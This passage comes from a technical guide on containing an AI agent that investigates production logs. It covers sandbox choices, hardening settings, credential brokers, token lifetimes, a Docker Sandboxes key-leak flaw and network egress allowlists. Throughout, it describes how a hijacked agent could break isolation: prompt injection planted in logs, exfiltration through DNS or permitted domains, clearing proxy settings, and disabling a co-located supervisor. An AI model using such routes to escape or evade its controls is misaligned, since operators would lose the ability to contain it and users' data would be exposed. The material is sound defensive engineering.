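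Sources disagree on whether this is stronger than gVisor. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* rates gVisor below full virtualization because gVisor relies on the host's operating system. Anthropic cautions that a virtual machine isn't automatically more secure, since much depends on the hypervisor and the device code. Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked whether each product could reach 14 kernel features involved in past escapes, and their results support that caution. gVisor could reach 5 of the features and Firecracker 7, even though gVisor's filter allows more system calls. One microVM product had no filter on its calls to the host. An operator therefore has to examine the particular product and its settings as well as the type of mechanism.

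Start-up times can be misleading because they measure different things. According to Anthropic, Firecracker can boot a machine in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. *Nanvix* (2026), which proposes a new design for small virtual machines, timed several existing systems on one server from the request for a small web program to its first reply, including the time to set up the network and start the program. Some of the virtual machines started from a snapshot, the saved state of an already booted machine.

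| System | First reply from a cold start (median) | First reply from a snapshot (median) | Later replies (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | 3.3 ms | not tested | 0.12 ms |
| gVisor | 161 ms | not tested | 0.39 ms |
| Cloud Hypervisor (microVM) | 1,048 ms | 41 ms | 0.20 ms |
| Firecracker (microVM) | 1,055 ms | 69 ms | 0.24 ms |

gVisor usually started much faster than the microVMs without snapshots, but about one start in a hundred took 1.19 seconds or more. Once running, it answered more slowly than either microVM. The test program was tiny, and a real diagnostic session also has to load tools and data. *Readie* (2026), a system for running agents' code, therefore uses snapshots that already contain the libraries and datasets a script is likely to need. Its developers tried it on 15,000 scripts and found that both start-up and total running time fell.

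### Settings for the example agent's sandbox

A strong isolation mechanism helps little if its configuration leaves an opening. Narasimha gives a Kubernetes definition for a sandbox that uses gVisor or Kata Containers to run agent-written code, and Anthropic's guide gives a similar one for Docker. Their settings, applied to the example agent, are as follows.

- Scripts run as an ordinary user instead of root, the administrator account. Unless the operator configures a translation between accounts, root inside a container is also root to the host's kernel, so a script that escaped would control the machine. A related setting prevents programs from gaining further rights after they start.
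- The root file system is read-only, apart from a scratch folder of 512 MiB. A script can't replace an installed program that a later command will use.
- The sandbox has no added kernel capabilities, and the operator removes the default ones. Linux divides root's powers into named capabilities, such as changing network settings. Without them, a script can't use those powers even if it finds a way to become root inside the sandbox.
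- There is no service token in the file system. Kubernetes by default gives each container a token for the cluster's API, and any script could use it. The agent's log queries and staging restart go through a service outside the sandbox instead.
- None of the host's folders appear inside the sandbox, so scripts can't read or alter the host's files. The container engine's socket, the local connection over which the engine receives commands, is also absent. A script that could command the engine would have most of the engine's power over the host.
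- Scripts can use at most one processor core, 1 GiB of memory and 512 MiB of temporary disk space. These limits prevent a runaway script from starving the production containers on the same machine. Anthropic's version also allows no more than 100 processes, which stops a program that endlessly copies itself.
- Kubernetes destroys the sandbox when the investigation ends. Neither a planted file nor leftover customer data can then reach the next session. Narasimha advises against sharing a sandbox between users for the same reason.

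The memory limit should allow for brief peaks in use. In the coding tasks that *AgentCgroup* (2026) analyses, peak memory use reached 15.4 times the average. At that ratio, an agent that averages 100 MB could briefly need about 1.5 GB, and a limit of a few times the average would stop legitimate work. But if the limits allow for every peak, the combined limits of many sandboxes may exceed the machine's memory. The operator can run a sample of past investigations, set the limit just above their peaks, and keep the sandboxes on machines that don't serve customers.

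Every sandbox also has to use these settings. In Narasimha's architecture, a namespace policy makes Kubernetes reject any container that asks for administrator privileges or access to host folders. Each sandbox definition also identifies its software by a cryptographic fingerprint, so nobody can silently replace it with another version under the same name. Narasimha reports no measurements of how well the configuration resists attack, and lists flaws in gVisor or Kata as a remaining risk.

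These settings matter for virtual machines too, because a script can use a cluster token left inside a microVM without breaking out of it. The agent's runtime also needs its own sandbox because it handles the same untrusted text, even though it doesn't run the scripts.

### Files that trusted software picks up later

Even when a sandbox works perfectly, a harmful file the agent wrote can do damage once someone runs it outside the sandbox, for example when an engineer copies the example agent's script to her laptop and runs it while logged in to the cloud account. In *Names Are Not Objects* (2026), sandboxing the agent's commands stopped none of the eight attacks in which a developer later ran files from the agent's workspace outside the sandbox.

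NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, considers three controls mandatory for coding agents: restricting outgoing network connections, blocking writes outside the agent's workspace folder, and blocking writes to configuration files wherever they are. The operating system must enforce both write restrictions.

Isolation requires both file rules, the one that blocks writes outside the workspace and the one that protects configuration files. Other software uses start-up files, programs and settings outside the workspace without user approval. If an agent could change them, its commands might run the next time a user opened a shell. Protecting only configuration files would leave the programs exposed. Workspaces can also contain configuration files that set which commands a coding tool runs automatically, which ones need no approval, or how the agent should behave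 in later sessions. According to NVIDIA, commands from such files often run outside the sandbox, so an agent that could edit them might escape its limits while writing only inside the permitted folder. The altered file could also reach everyone who copies the project.

Under NVIDIA's rule, a user may approve some of an agent's writes outside the workspace case by case, but may not approve its edits to agent configuration files. A person has to make those changes by hand. This removes the risk that a tired user clicks through a request that would loosen every later restriction. Company policy should also list critical paths outside the workspace that agents cannot access even with a user's approval.

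The example agent complicates this because its job includes proposing configuration changes. It must be able to edit the files that describe the web service, but not those that configure the agent itself, the developers' tools or the deployment pipeline. The operator can give the agent a temporary copy of the web service's configuration and let only a pull request leave the sandbox. The service that opens the pull request checks the names of the changed files against a list of permitted ones and rejects any others. While preparing the request, it must treat the files as data and run nothing from the workspace, because otherwise trusted software could run a file the agent wrote.

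Protecting a list of configuration files still lets the agent write to ordinary source code and tests, which somebody will eventually run. Blocking those writes would make most coding agents useless. Instead, a person can review changes before they are applied. Sandlock can capture a script's writes in a separate layer, which the operator then applies or discards. Anthropic's guide describes the same arrangement with an overlay filesystem, which places a layer for new writes over the original files. This works only if the reviewer reads the changes before any tool runs them, and how well it works depends on the reviewer's understanding of them. Any tests needed before approval should run in another sandbox.

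The sandbox also needs limits on which files enter it. Anthropic warns that a folder of source code may contain passwords and access keys, which a script can read even if the folder is read-only. Copying only the necessary files is safer than exposing a whole project and trying to exclude the dangerous ones. NVIDIA recommends blocking reads outside the workspace but doesn't make it mandatory.

### Whether every agent needs a virtual machine

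Giving every agent its own virtual machine would keep the example agent from sharing a kernel with production containers. *Tracekit Box* (2026) proposes a separate Firecracker machine for every agent job, describing this as the strongest isolation that still starts quickly enough. The operator also knows exactly what may leave the virtual machine, because its only communication channels are those the host provides.

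Start-up time is little reason to avoid virtual machines if one machine serves the whole session. At the median that *Nanvix* reports for Firecracker, one machine would add about one second to an investigation of 60 commands, and a fresh machine for each command would add about 63 seconds. Snapshots would reduce the 63 seconds to about 4. A fresh sandbox for each command limits what one hostile script can leave for the next, but Sandlock can provide that inside the session's virtual machine with less overhead.

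A sandbox's overhead matters more for some agents than for others. *Caging the Agents* considers gVisor's overhead acceptable because the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. But in the coding tasks that *AgentCgroup* analyses, the operating system and the programs it runs account for 55% to 60% of the total time. A sandbox that slowed this work by 30% would lengthen the whole task by about 17%. The example agent mostly reads logs and waits for the model, so the slowdown should affect it less than it would an agent that compiles software all day.

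Cloud customers often rent virtual machines, so running Kata Containers on them means placing one virtual machine inside another, which can slow programs further. Wu and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which this nesting more than doubled container start-up time and cut the throughput of some programs by a factor of up to 4.3. In their own tests on agent tasks, nested Kata-style containers took about a third longer than the new design they propose. The difference fell to 1% when the host assigned memory in 2 MB blocks instead of 4 KB blocks. However, larger blocks waste memory, using 23.3% more on average in their recordings of a coding agent. An operator can avoid the nesting by renting physical servers, or by running the sandboxes on separate rented machines that host nothing valuable.

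Sandboxes can restrict what engineers are able to do. *SideKernel* (2026) compared five sandboxes for coding agents on 23 tests of everyday capabilities. Two of them, including SideKernel, passed 19 tests, and the other three passed 12. Engineers who can't do their work in a sandbox may stop using it. Someone also has to keep the isolation software up to date. Narasimha found that Google's and Microsoft's Kubernetes services offer managed sandboxes, while customers of Amazon's have to install and patch their own. Among the products Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined, the delay in adopting a new version of the isolation engine ranged from none to more than 471 days. A virtual machine with a known, unpatched flaw may be a worse choice than an up-to-date gVisor.

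NVIDIA lists a separate kernel as recommended rather than mandatory. That seems reasonable for a coding agent on a laptop, where files and network access offer easier routes to harm than a kernel flaw does. The example agent, however, should have a microVM or gVisor sandbox for each session, because strangers can plant text in its logs, and its scripts run on the same cluster as production. An agent that can call only a few fixed tools, with no shell and no way to run its own code, has much less need for this isolation.

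A virtual machine also leaves open where to run the supervisor, the software that enforces the agent's policy, checks its connections and keeps the log. If the supervisor runs in the same virtual machine as the agent, a script that takes over the machine can switch it off or alter the log. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites agents that have escaped both containers and virtual machines through misconfigurations and software flaws. It places the agent and its supervisor in separate virtual machines, which the processor's hardware protects from each other and from the host. Every file and network request from the agent's machine has to pass through the supervisor's machine, even if the agent controls its own kernel.

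The operator no longer has to trust the host's operating system to enforce the policy, but still has to trust the processor, its firmware and everything in the supervisor's machine, including a full kernel. In tests on a development board, file performance fell by less than 15% and network throughput by 51% to 70%. Abdollahi and colleagues had to modify the processor's firmware, so most operators can't adopt the design today. They can still run the supervisor outside the agent's virtual machine and send its log to a separate system that the agent has no permission to change.

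## Limiting the agent's credentials

The example agent's sandbox contains no token, so a service outside it has to hold the credentials and use them for the agent. A hijacked agent can misuse this service, and how much it gains depends largely on how the service obtains its credentials and where the service can send them.

### Identity, credential, scope and destination

People often say "token" or "key" when they mean one of four different things.

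| Property | Question it answers | For the example agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who is asking? | The agent's own account, separate from any engineer's |
| Credential | What proves it? | A token that expires after 15 minutes |
| Scope | What does the credential permit? | Reading the failing service's logs |
| Audience or destination | Where does it work? | The cloud provider's log API |

An operator who gets a credential's identity, lifetime or scope right may still get the others wrong. An agent with its own identity and a 15-minute token may still have an administrator's scope, and a read-only key may never expire. If several agents share an identity, the audit log can't show which of them deleted a server.

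A token's audience is a field that names the service meant to accept it, and the receiving service enforces it. If the example agent's log token arrives at the billing API, the billing API rejects it because the audience is wrong. This check can't stop a program from sending the token to a stranger, who can then present it to the log API. A destination limit prevents that at the sending end, for example through a proxy that adds the token only to requests for one domain. Destination limits matter most for API keys, the fixed strings that many companies issue to customers, because the keys usually don't expire and anyone who receives one can use it.

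### From workload identity to a cloud credential

Narasimha recommends giving agents cloud access through workload identity, in which the platform issues a running program an identity that it exchanges for short-lived credentials. Every agent, and every kind of tool service it calls, has its own Kubernetes service account, which is an account for programs rather than people. Creating an access key and copying it into a file is simpler, but such a key typically works from anywhere until someone deletes it.

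Suppose the example agent asks for recent errors in the failing web service. A small query service outside the sandbox handles these requests and serves only this agent. On AWS, the query service can obtain its credentials as follows.

1. In advance, the operator creates a service account for the query service and a cloud role that can read only the failing service's logs. The role's trust policy, which states who may take on the role, names the cluster and this service account.
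2. When Kubernetes starts the query service, it places a signed token in the container. The token names the service account, the cluster that issued it, the AWS token service as its audience, and an expiry time.
3. The query service sends this token to the AWS token service and asks for the role.
4. The token service checks the signature, audience and expiry time, and compares the service account with the trust policy.
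5. If everything matches, the token service returns temporary credentials for the role. The query service uses them to sign its request to the log API.
6. The log API evaluates the role's policies and returns the log lines. The provider's audit log records which role made the request.

Nobody has to store or replace a permanent key, but security depends on the trust policy in step 1. If the policy names the cluster but no service account, any program in the cluster that can get a suitable token can assume the role.

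A thief could exchange the Kubernetes token in step 2 for cloud credentials until it expires, so Narasimha wants these tokens to be short-lived and tied to one audience. For programs outside Kubernetes or spread over several clusters, he suggests SPIFFE, a standard for issuing identities to software.

### Requests on behalf of a person

When a person asks the agent for something, the query service has to check that person's permissions as well as the agent's. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (Internet Engineering Task Force, RFC 8693, 2020) defines a way to put both identities into one token.

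The contractor's request for a summary of production errors would then go as follows.

1. The contractor logs in, and his request reaches the agent's gateway with a token that identifies him. The gateway is the program through which all the agent's tool calls pass.
2. The gateway sends two tokens to an authorisation server, the service that issues tokens. One identifies the contractor and the other identifies the agent. The gateway also states which service it wants to contact and what it wants to do there.
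3. The authorisation server checks both tokens and whether this agent may act for this person. It then issues a new token with a narrower scope.
4. The query service checks the new token and allows only what both the contractor and the agent may do. It refuses the production logs, because the contractor has no access to them, but would return the staging logs.

The new token contains these fields, among others:

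| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` (subject) | The contractor | The person for whom the agent acts |
| `act` (actor) | The example agent | The program that acts |
| `aud` (audience) | The query service | The service meant to accept the token |
| `scope` | Read logs | The most that the token permits |
| `exp` (expiry) | Five minutes after issue | When the token stops working |

RFC 8693 defines the exchange and the fields but leaves the comparison in step 4 to the service. A service that checked only `sub` would ignore the agent's limits, while checking only `act` would make the agent a confused deputy again. The standard also permits a token that names only the person, in which case the query service's log can't show that an agent was involved. If the agent hands the task to a second agent, the token can list both, but services must base access on the person and the current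 actor.

The Kubernetes API server doesn't make this comparison either. Narasimha suggests using its impersonation feature, which lets an agent name the person it is acting for in each request. An RBAC rule limits the people the agent may name, and the audit log records both identities. But Kubernetes then applies only the person's permissions, so an operator who wants the agent's limits to hold has to exclude administrators from the people it may name. Rules that apply to the agent's name may also stop working, because Kubernetes replaces that name with the person's before it evaluates the rules.

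### The cloud metadata service

Cloud providers run a metadata service for the machines they rent out. At a fixed address that only the machine itself can reach, the service supplies temporary credentials for the machine's role, among other things, so software on the machine needs no stored key. The service typically can identify only the machine a request comes from, so any program on that machine may be able to obtain the same credentials.

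A sandbox with no service token and no stored secrets can therefore still acquire the machine's role if its network reaches that address. In a Kubernetes cluster, this role often permits tasks such as downloading container images and attaching disks, and engineers may have added permissions for other programs on the machine. A review of the example agent's own role would show none of these permissions. Docker's *17,600 Actions* lists ambient credentials among the risks of running agents, and the metadata service is a common source of them. Short credential lifetimes don't help here, because a program can request new credentials whenever the old ones expire.

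The operator should block the metadata service's address for every sandbox that doesn't need it. If a sandbox's traffic goes through a proxy on the same machine, the proxy must refuse the address too, because the metadata service would handle the proxy's requests as the machine's own. On AWS, the operator can also limit how many network hops the service's response travels. This keeps the response from reaching many containers that have a separate network, but a container that shares the machine's network still receives it.

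A few containers need the metadata service. On Google's Kubernetes platform, workload identity uses a local metadata server that returns each container's own credentials instead of the machine's. On that platform, the example agent's query service would need access to this server, but its script sandbox would not.

### How a credential broker works

The query service is a simple credential broker, a service outside the sandbox that authenticates the agent's requests without giving the agent the secret. Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in microVMs, has a broker that can handle many kinds of web request. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes how the broker adds an API key to a request.

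1. The user stores the key in the host's keychain, the operating system's protected store for passwords. Alternatively, the user registers a command that fetches the key from a password manager when the broker needs it.
2. Inside the sandbox, a placeholder such as "proxy-managed" takes the key's place.
3. The agent sends a web request with the placeholder, and a proxy on the host intercepts it.
4. The proxy compares the request with the agent's kit, a packaged configuration that lists the services the agent uses, their domains and the part of the request that carries the key.
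5. If the request matches, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.

A third-party kit also needs the user's approval before it can use a stored key. The approval records the service and the permitted domains, while the keychain holds the key itself.

Encryption complicates step 5 because most web requests are encrypted between the program and the destination, so a proxy can't alter them. Anthropic describes two solutions. The proxy can decrypt each request, add the credential and encrypt it again, provided the programs in the sandbox trust the proxy's certificate. Otherwise the operator can give the agent a tool that passes its command to an outside service, which makes the authenticated request itself. The first option works with many existing programs, but the proxy can read all the traffic it decrypts and becomes part of the trusted computing base.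 Some programs ignore proxy settings and connect directly, so the operator has to redirect or block those connections.

Some of Docker's options weaken the separation. A kit can have a real login token passed into the sandbox, and an agent that logs in from inside may store its token there. On a Linux machine without a keychain, Docker stores keys in a file, and any program with access to that file can copy them. Keys for services such as GitHub are available to all sandboxes by default, though the user can restrict a key to one sandbox.

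*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that instead uses containers to separate the secret. On Kubernetes, Agyn runs each agent in a pod, a group of containers that start together and share a network address.

1. When a user sends a message, the platform creates a pod for that task and issues it an X.509 identity, a certificate with a matching private key.
2. The agent runs in one container, and each tool server runs in another with its own files and processes. The platform puts a secret only into the container that needs it, never into the agent's.
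3. The agent calls a tool over the pod's internal network, and the tool makes the authenticated request.
4. To contact one of the platform's own services, the pod proves its identity as the connection opens, before any application code runs. Policies allow each agent to reach only the services it needs.
5. After five minutes of inactivity, by default, the platform stops the pod and deletes its identity. The workspace remains for the next session, along with any secret that a script saved there.

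A copied X.509 certificate is useless without its private key, which the holder uses to prove ownership without sending the key. The certificate is therefore safer in transit than an ordinary token, but a thief who can read both the certificate and key files can still use them.

Docker Sandboxes puts a virtual machine boundary between the agent and the secret, while Agyn runs the tool's container in the same pod as the agent's. Benkovich and Valkov leave the choice of isolation mechanism to the operator. Even with Kata Containers, which runs each pod in one virtual machine, the agent and the tool would share a kernel, and a flaw in that kernel could expose the secret. Benkovich and Valkov conclude that even a compromised model can't leak credentials, but they report no tests against an attacker. Their conclusion also depends on the tools, since a tool that printed its settings in an error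 message would give the agent the secret.

### What an agent can do without seeing the secret

A broker hides a secret from the agent but still lets the agent use it. If a proxy added an administrator's token to every request to the Kubernetes API, the example agent could do everything an administrator can without seeing the token. The same applies to how Docker handles SSH keys, which engineers use to log in to other machines and sign their code changes. Programs in the sandbox can't copy the private key, but they can request signatures from the host, so a hijacked agent could still sign a change in the engineer's name.

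A thief who copies a key can use it from another computer long after the session ends. An agent that sends its requests through a broker, instead of holding the key itself, can act only while the broker accepts them. The broker can log each request and refuse those outside its rules.

Those rules need to be narrower than a list of domains. Docker's built-in GitHub credential, for example, covers six domains, including one where users publish snippets of text. If the token's scope permits it, a hijacked agent could publish customer data there from the engineer's account. Anthropic warns that permissive credentials create the same problem on any approved domain.

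*17,600 Actions* recommends giving each operation the narrowest possible interface and limiting access by task and destination. For the example agent, this favours several small brokers over one general proxy. The query service can accept a time range and a search term, and supply the web service's name on its own. A planted instruction can't make the single-purpose restart service act on another deployment. A general proxy still suits the key to the model provider's API, because the runtime needs to send free text there. That key should have a spending limit, since a hijacked agent could run up a large bill.

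### How long a stolen token stays usable

A broker can itself leak a token, for example through a log file or a flaw in its code. The token's lifetime then limits how long a thief can use it. AWS role sessions can last from 15 minutes to 12 hours, depending on the role's settings.

Let *L* be a token's lifetime and *t* its age when someone steals it. The remaining time is *L* − *t*. If the theft is equally likely at any age from 0 to *L*, the average remaining time is

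(1/*L*) ∫₀ᴸ (*L* − *t*) d*t* = *L*/2

A stolen 15-minute token therefore stays usable for 7.5 minutes on average and a 12-hour token for 6 hours. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The theft happens at a random moment in the token's life.
- The thief can use the token immediately.
- The thief can't renew the token or obtain another.
- Nobody revokes the token before it expires.

The first assumption is often too favourable to the operator, because many programs fetch a new token before the old one expires. If the query service replaces its 15-minute token every 10 minutes, the current token is on average 5 minutes old when stolen and has 10 minutes left. A thief who already controls the program can take each token as soon as it arrives.

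Renewal matters even more, because a thief who controls the query service can request new credentials every 15 minutes for as long as the intrusion lasts. The 15-minute lifetime therefore doesn't limit how long the thief has access. A thief could also copy the Kubernetes token from step 2 of the earlier exchange. If that token lasts a day, a thief who can reach the AWS token service can keep exchanging it for new 15-minute credentials until it expires.

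If the thief needs time *d* to start using the token, the chance that it still works is 1 − *d*/*L* when *d* is less than *L*, and zero otherwise.

| Delay before use | 15-minute token | 12-hour token |
|---|---|---|
| 51 seconds | 94% | 99.9% |
| 5 minutes | 67% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 0% | 92% |
| 1 week | 0% | 0% |

Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published 300 container images with decoy keys for AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026). In the first round of 100 images, bots first used the AWS keys after a median of 51 seconds, and had tried 93% of them within five minutes and all of them within 15. Even a credential that expires after 15 minutes offers little protection against thieves this fast. However, keys in public images are unusually easy to find, so a token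 stolen from a broker may take longer to reach someone who can use it.

The OpenAI and Anthropic keys followed a different pattern. Bots tested the OpenAI keys soon after publication and then mostly left them alone for several weeks. About a month after the last image, someone used a single key for 143 requests in under 24 hours and emptied the account. Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis suspect that thieves had resold the keys. Expiring the key after 12 hours would have prevented that loss.

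Scope also made a difference. In the second round, some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys had restricted permissions, and nobody used them to consume model tokens. The researchers infer that the bots could tell restricted keys from unrestricted ones. A narrow scope limits the damage immediately, whereas a short lifetime helps only after the token expires.

Very short lifetimes also have a drawback, because each renewal requires a working token service, and an outage may disable that service just when the example agent has to investigate. For tokens that can only read one service's logs, an operator may reasonably accept a one-hour lifetime instead of 15 minutes.

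### Keeping a credential tied to its destination

A broker protects a key only as long as it sends the key to the right place. Docker Sandboxes failed to ensure this from version 0.43.0 until version 0.55.0, which Docker released on 30 November 2026. According to Docker's description of the flaw, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), the affected versions recorded the destinations a user had approved but did not enforce them when the proxy added a key for a third-party kit. If the kit later changed its destination, the proxy could send the real key to an attacker's server.

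Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found the flaw. Her *CVE-2026-136998* describes how a kit could obtain one honest approval and then redirect the key through an update. The attack worked only if the user had already approved the service and then started the modified kit. Intruder lists the severity as medium, at 5.6 out of 10. PCQuest reports that the demonstration used a test credential and that the disclosure does not confirm widespread exploitation. The flaw affected thirteen services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub.

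The attacker did not need to escape the microVM, because the proxy that sent the key ran on the host and had legitimate access to the key. The missing control was a check, each time the proxy used the key, that the request was going to the approved destination. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) explains that the traffic looked normal in the logs because they did not show that the proxy had added a key to the request.

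After the correction described in IT之家's Chinese news report *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, the proxy enforces approved destinations separately for API keys and OAuth logins, and treats an approval that lists no destination as missing. Docker had made a related change on 3 November, when version 0.51.0 stopped adding custom secrets with no listed destination.

Any broker must check the destination of every request that carries a credential against an approved list that the agent and its kit can't edit. A new destination needs a new approval, even if the service's name stays the same. For each of these requests, the broker should also log the credential, the agent and the destination. An assessor can test the destination check by approving one destination for a dummy key, changing the configuration to another and confirming that the key doesn't arrive there.

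A new approval protects the key only if someone examines the new destination, and the example agent often runs when nobody is there to check. Docker's design withholds a third-party kit's credential if the credential has no approval and no user can answer the prompt. This default is sensible for the example agent too. An update that changes a destination might interrupt an investigation at night, but the key would stay on the host until an engineer had reviewed the change.

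## Restricting the agent's network access

A credential broker controls where secrets go, but the example agent also handles other data that could do harm if leaked. If a log contains customer details, a program in the sandbox can send them to any address it can reach. Under default-deny egress, the network blocks all outgoing traffic (egress) except connections to destinations on an egress allowlist. A list of forbidden destinations would protect much less, because an attacker can rent a server with a new address in minutes.

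Egress limits also protect external systems. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the sandboxes used for a recent model, warns that agents with unrestricted access can harm these systems through their actions or just by sending too many requests.

### What each kind of filter can check

An operator can block all traffic, filter it by address, filter it by domain name, or inspect each request at a proxy.

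| Control | Information it uses | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| No network | None | Data that leaves through files or local channels |
| Address filter | Destination address, port and protocol | Which of several sites at one address a program contacts, and what it sends |
| Domain filter | The name a program looks up or gives to a proxy | What the program sends, and sometimes its true destination |
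| Inspecting proxy | The type, path and content of each web request | Sensitive data in a form its rules don't recognise |

Blocking all network access is the simplest control. Anthropic explains that in a container with Docker's networking switched off, direct connections and name lookups fail. Programs inside the container can still use any local channel the operator deliberately provides.

An address filter works equally well on encrypted traffic, because the destination address is never encrypted. It suits internal services with fixed addresses, but large internet services change their addresses often, and one address may serve many unrelated sites. Narasimha therefore considers Kubernetes' address-based rules insufficient for external services and requires rules that use domain names.

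A program that contacts a site by name first looks up its address in the Domain Name System (DNS). Some firewalls monitor these lookups and open only the addresses that belong to permitted names, but they can't distinguish two sites that share an address. A proxy can instead check the hostname in the program's connection request against the allowlist. If the connection is encrypted, the proxy then relays the data without being able to read it. Anthropic warns that its own sandbox proxy relies by default on the name the program supplies, so code inside the sandbox may be able to name a permitted host and reach a different one.

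DNS lookups can also carry data out. A DNS server with no record of a name forwards the query to the server responsible for that domain. An attacker may control that server, and the name in the query can contain text from a log. A sandbox that can look up any name can therefore send data out slowly, even if the network blocks everything else. To prevent this, the operator can let the sandbox look up only internal names and have the proxy do external lookups after checking each name against the allowlist.

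An inspecting proxy decrypts each request and can apply rules to its method (the type of request, such as GET for reading or POST for submitting) and its path (the part of the address after the domain). Such rules can stop a hijacked agent from publishing data as a GitHub snippet. As *Aegis OS* (2026) points out, GitHub's API handles snippets and repositories at the same host, so a domain rule must allow or block both. A path rule can allow requests about one repository and block requests to publish snippets.

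Inspection takes more work to set up. Beam's developers had to install their proxy's certificate in the operating system's list of trusted certificates and again in the lists that individual programming languages use. Even with inspection, a rule that permits only GET requests mostly just prevents changes on the remote server. Such requests can still disclose customer data in their paths.

### Why proxy settings are not a boundary

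Operators often direct traffic to a proxy by setting environment variables. Most common tools follow these settings, according to Anthropic, but some connect directly, including the standard web request function of Node.js. A hijacked agent with a shell can also clear the variables with one command. Operators therefore also need a control outside the agent's reach that blocks connections bypassing the proxy.

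*Permission Denied* (2026), which evaluates coding agents in hardened environments, restricts network access with a firewall rule tied to the agent's user account. The rule rejects all traffic that bypasses the proxy, including traffic from programs the agent starts, and the agent lacks the administrator rights needed to change it. Before each agent starts, automated probes try the forbidden connections, attempt to get around the restrictions, and confirm that permitted operations still work. The evaluation replaces any sandbox that fails these checks.

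Alternatively, the sandbox can have no network access except a local socket that leads to the proxy. *Aegis OS* does this on Linux, where several agents may share a machine. Every connection to the proxy must therefore include a random token that belongs to one sandbox. Otherwise an agent could send requests with another agent's identity and permissions. This design fails safely, because a sandbox that loses its socket can't connect to anything. In *Permission Denied*'s arrangement, the agent can connect anywhere if someone deletes the firewall rule.

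### The example agent's egress allowlist

The example agent has two parts with different network needs. Its runtime exchanges text with the model and passes on tool calls, while a separate sandbox runs the scripts the model writes. For the runtime, the operator can start with an empty list of allowed destinations and add only those it needs.

- The model provider's API gets an entry, because the agent can't work without it. The connection goes through the proxy that adds the API key, and the proxy accepts only requests for model responses. It also has to remove any key the runtime supplies, or a hijacked agent could send data to an attacker's account with the same provider. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes this replacement in OpenShell, an open-source runtime for agents.
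- The tool gateway gets an entry. It leads to the services that query logs, restart the staging deployment and open pull requests.
- The cluster's DNS server gets an entry, limited to the names of the gateway and the proxy.
- The Kubernetes and cloud APIs get none, because the services behind the gateway contact them. Narasimha's agent likewise has no route to the Kubernetes API server. A cluster token that the agent finds in a log is then useless from inside the runtime.
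- The code host gets none, since the pull request service contacts it.
- Package registries get none. The operator installs the diagnostic tools in the sandbox image beforehand.
- The failing web service gets none. If the agent needs to know whether the service responds, a tool behind the gateway can request its health page and return the result.
- Other internal addresses, above all the cloud metadata service, get an explicit block. NVIDIA keeps such a block active in OpenShell even when a destination matches an allowlist entry, which helps if a permitted name turns out to lead to an internal address.

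The finished list has three entries, and only the model provider lies outside the operator's own systems. The script sandbox needs none of them. It can't open any connections, and it accepts only one, from the runtime, which delivers scripts and collects results. Narasimha also gives sandboxes no external access as a rule. If a task needs some, he sends the traffic through an inspecting proxy and asks for approval.

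The operator still has to accept that the model provider receives everything the agent reads. The agent can also leak data through a pull request, so outsiders must not be able to view the repository.

### Untrusted input, sensitive access and external communication

Narasimha builds these choices on a rule that he traces to Simon Willison and to Meta's "Agents Rule of Two". According to this rule, serious harm usually requires a session that combines three properties:

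- The agent reads untrusted input.
- It can access sensitive data or take privileged actions.
- It can communicate externally or change the state of a system.

An attacker who plants an instruction in a log can exploit it only if the agent also has sensitive access and external communication. The operator should therefore remove at least one of the three properties from each session, or require a person's approval when a session has all three. The example agent needs untrusted input because its job is to read logs that contain strangers' text, and it needs sensitive access because the production logs may hold customer data. It can most easily give up external communication.

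However, the last property includes changing state, and the example agent can restart a deployment and open a pull request. Read strictly, the rule still requires a person to approve both. A person already reviews each pull request before it takes effect. An operator can reasonably make an exception for the restart and let it run under an automatic rule, because restarting one staging deployment can hardly carry data to an outsider and affects no customers. The rule treats each property as present or absent, which makes it easy to check but gives little indication of how much harm a particular permission allows.

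The rule also applies to only one session at a time. Notes that the agent saves from an investigation can contain a planted instruction, so a later session that reads them has untrusted input even if it never opens a log. And the rule is aimed at attackers, but most of the harmful incidents that Wang and colleagues classified involved no attacker. An agent with trusted input and broad permissions could have caused many of them.

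### OpenShell and Airlock

The allowlist needs enforcement software that keeps working even if the agent attacks it. Abdollahi and colleagues describe how OpenShell divides this work between four main components. Users create agents and supply policies and credentials through OpenShell's gateway, which is separate from the example agent's tool gateway. The sandbox holds the agent and a broker, here a small unprivileged process that intercepts the agent's connections and handles no secrets. The supervisor runs outside the sandbox and decides which connections to allow. The compute driver starts the sandbox and the supervisor separately and blocks every network path out of the sandbox except the channel to the supervisor.

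1. A program in the sandbox tries to open a connection. The broker catches the attempt and forwards it to the supervisor.
2. The supervisor compares the connection with the policy, which can name the destination, the port and the program that may use them.
3. If the operator has set up inspection for this destination, the supervisor decrypts the request and checks its method and path. NVIDIA points out that it can then allow a read while blocking a write through the same API. *Steerability via constraints* (2026), which describes a competing sandbox, notes that this requires a temporary certificate authority in the sandbox.
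4. The supervisor opens the real connection itself, adds a credential if the policy provides for one, and passes the data back and forth.

If the agent disables the broker, it gains no additional network access, because the fence blocks everything except the channel to the supervisor. In an earlier version that NVIDIA documented, the supervisor ran inside each sandbox, so an agent that took over the whole sandbox might have taken over the supervisor too.

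The check on the calling program is weaker than the rest. If only Git may contact the code host, a diagnostic script can't do so directly, but the agent can run Git with any arguments. Operators also need to protect the policy. NVIDIA's OpenShell allows changes to its network rules while a sandbox is running, but fixes most file and process restrictions at the start. Anyone who can send such a change can remove the network restrictions, so the agent must have no access to OpenShell's gateway.

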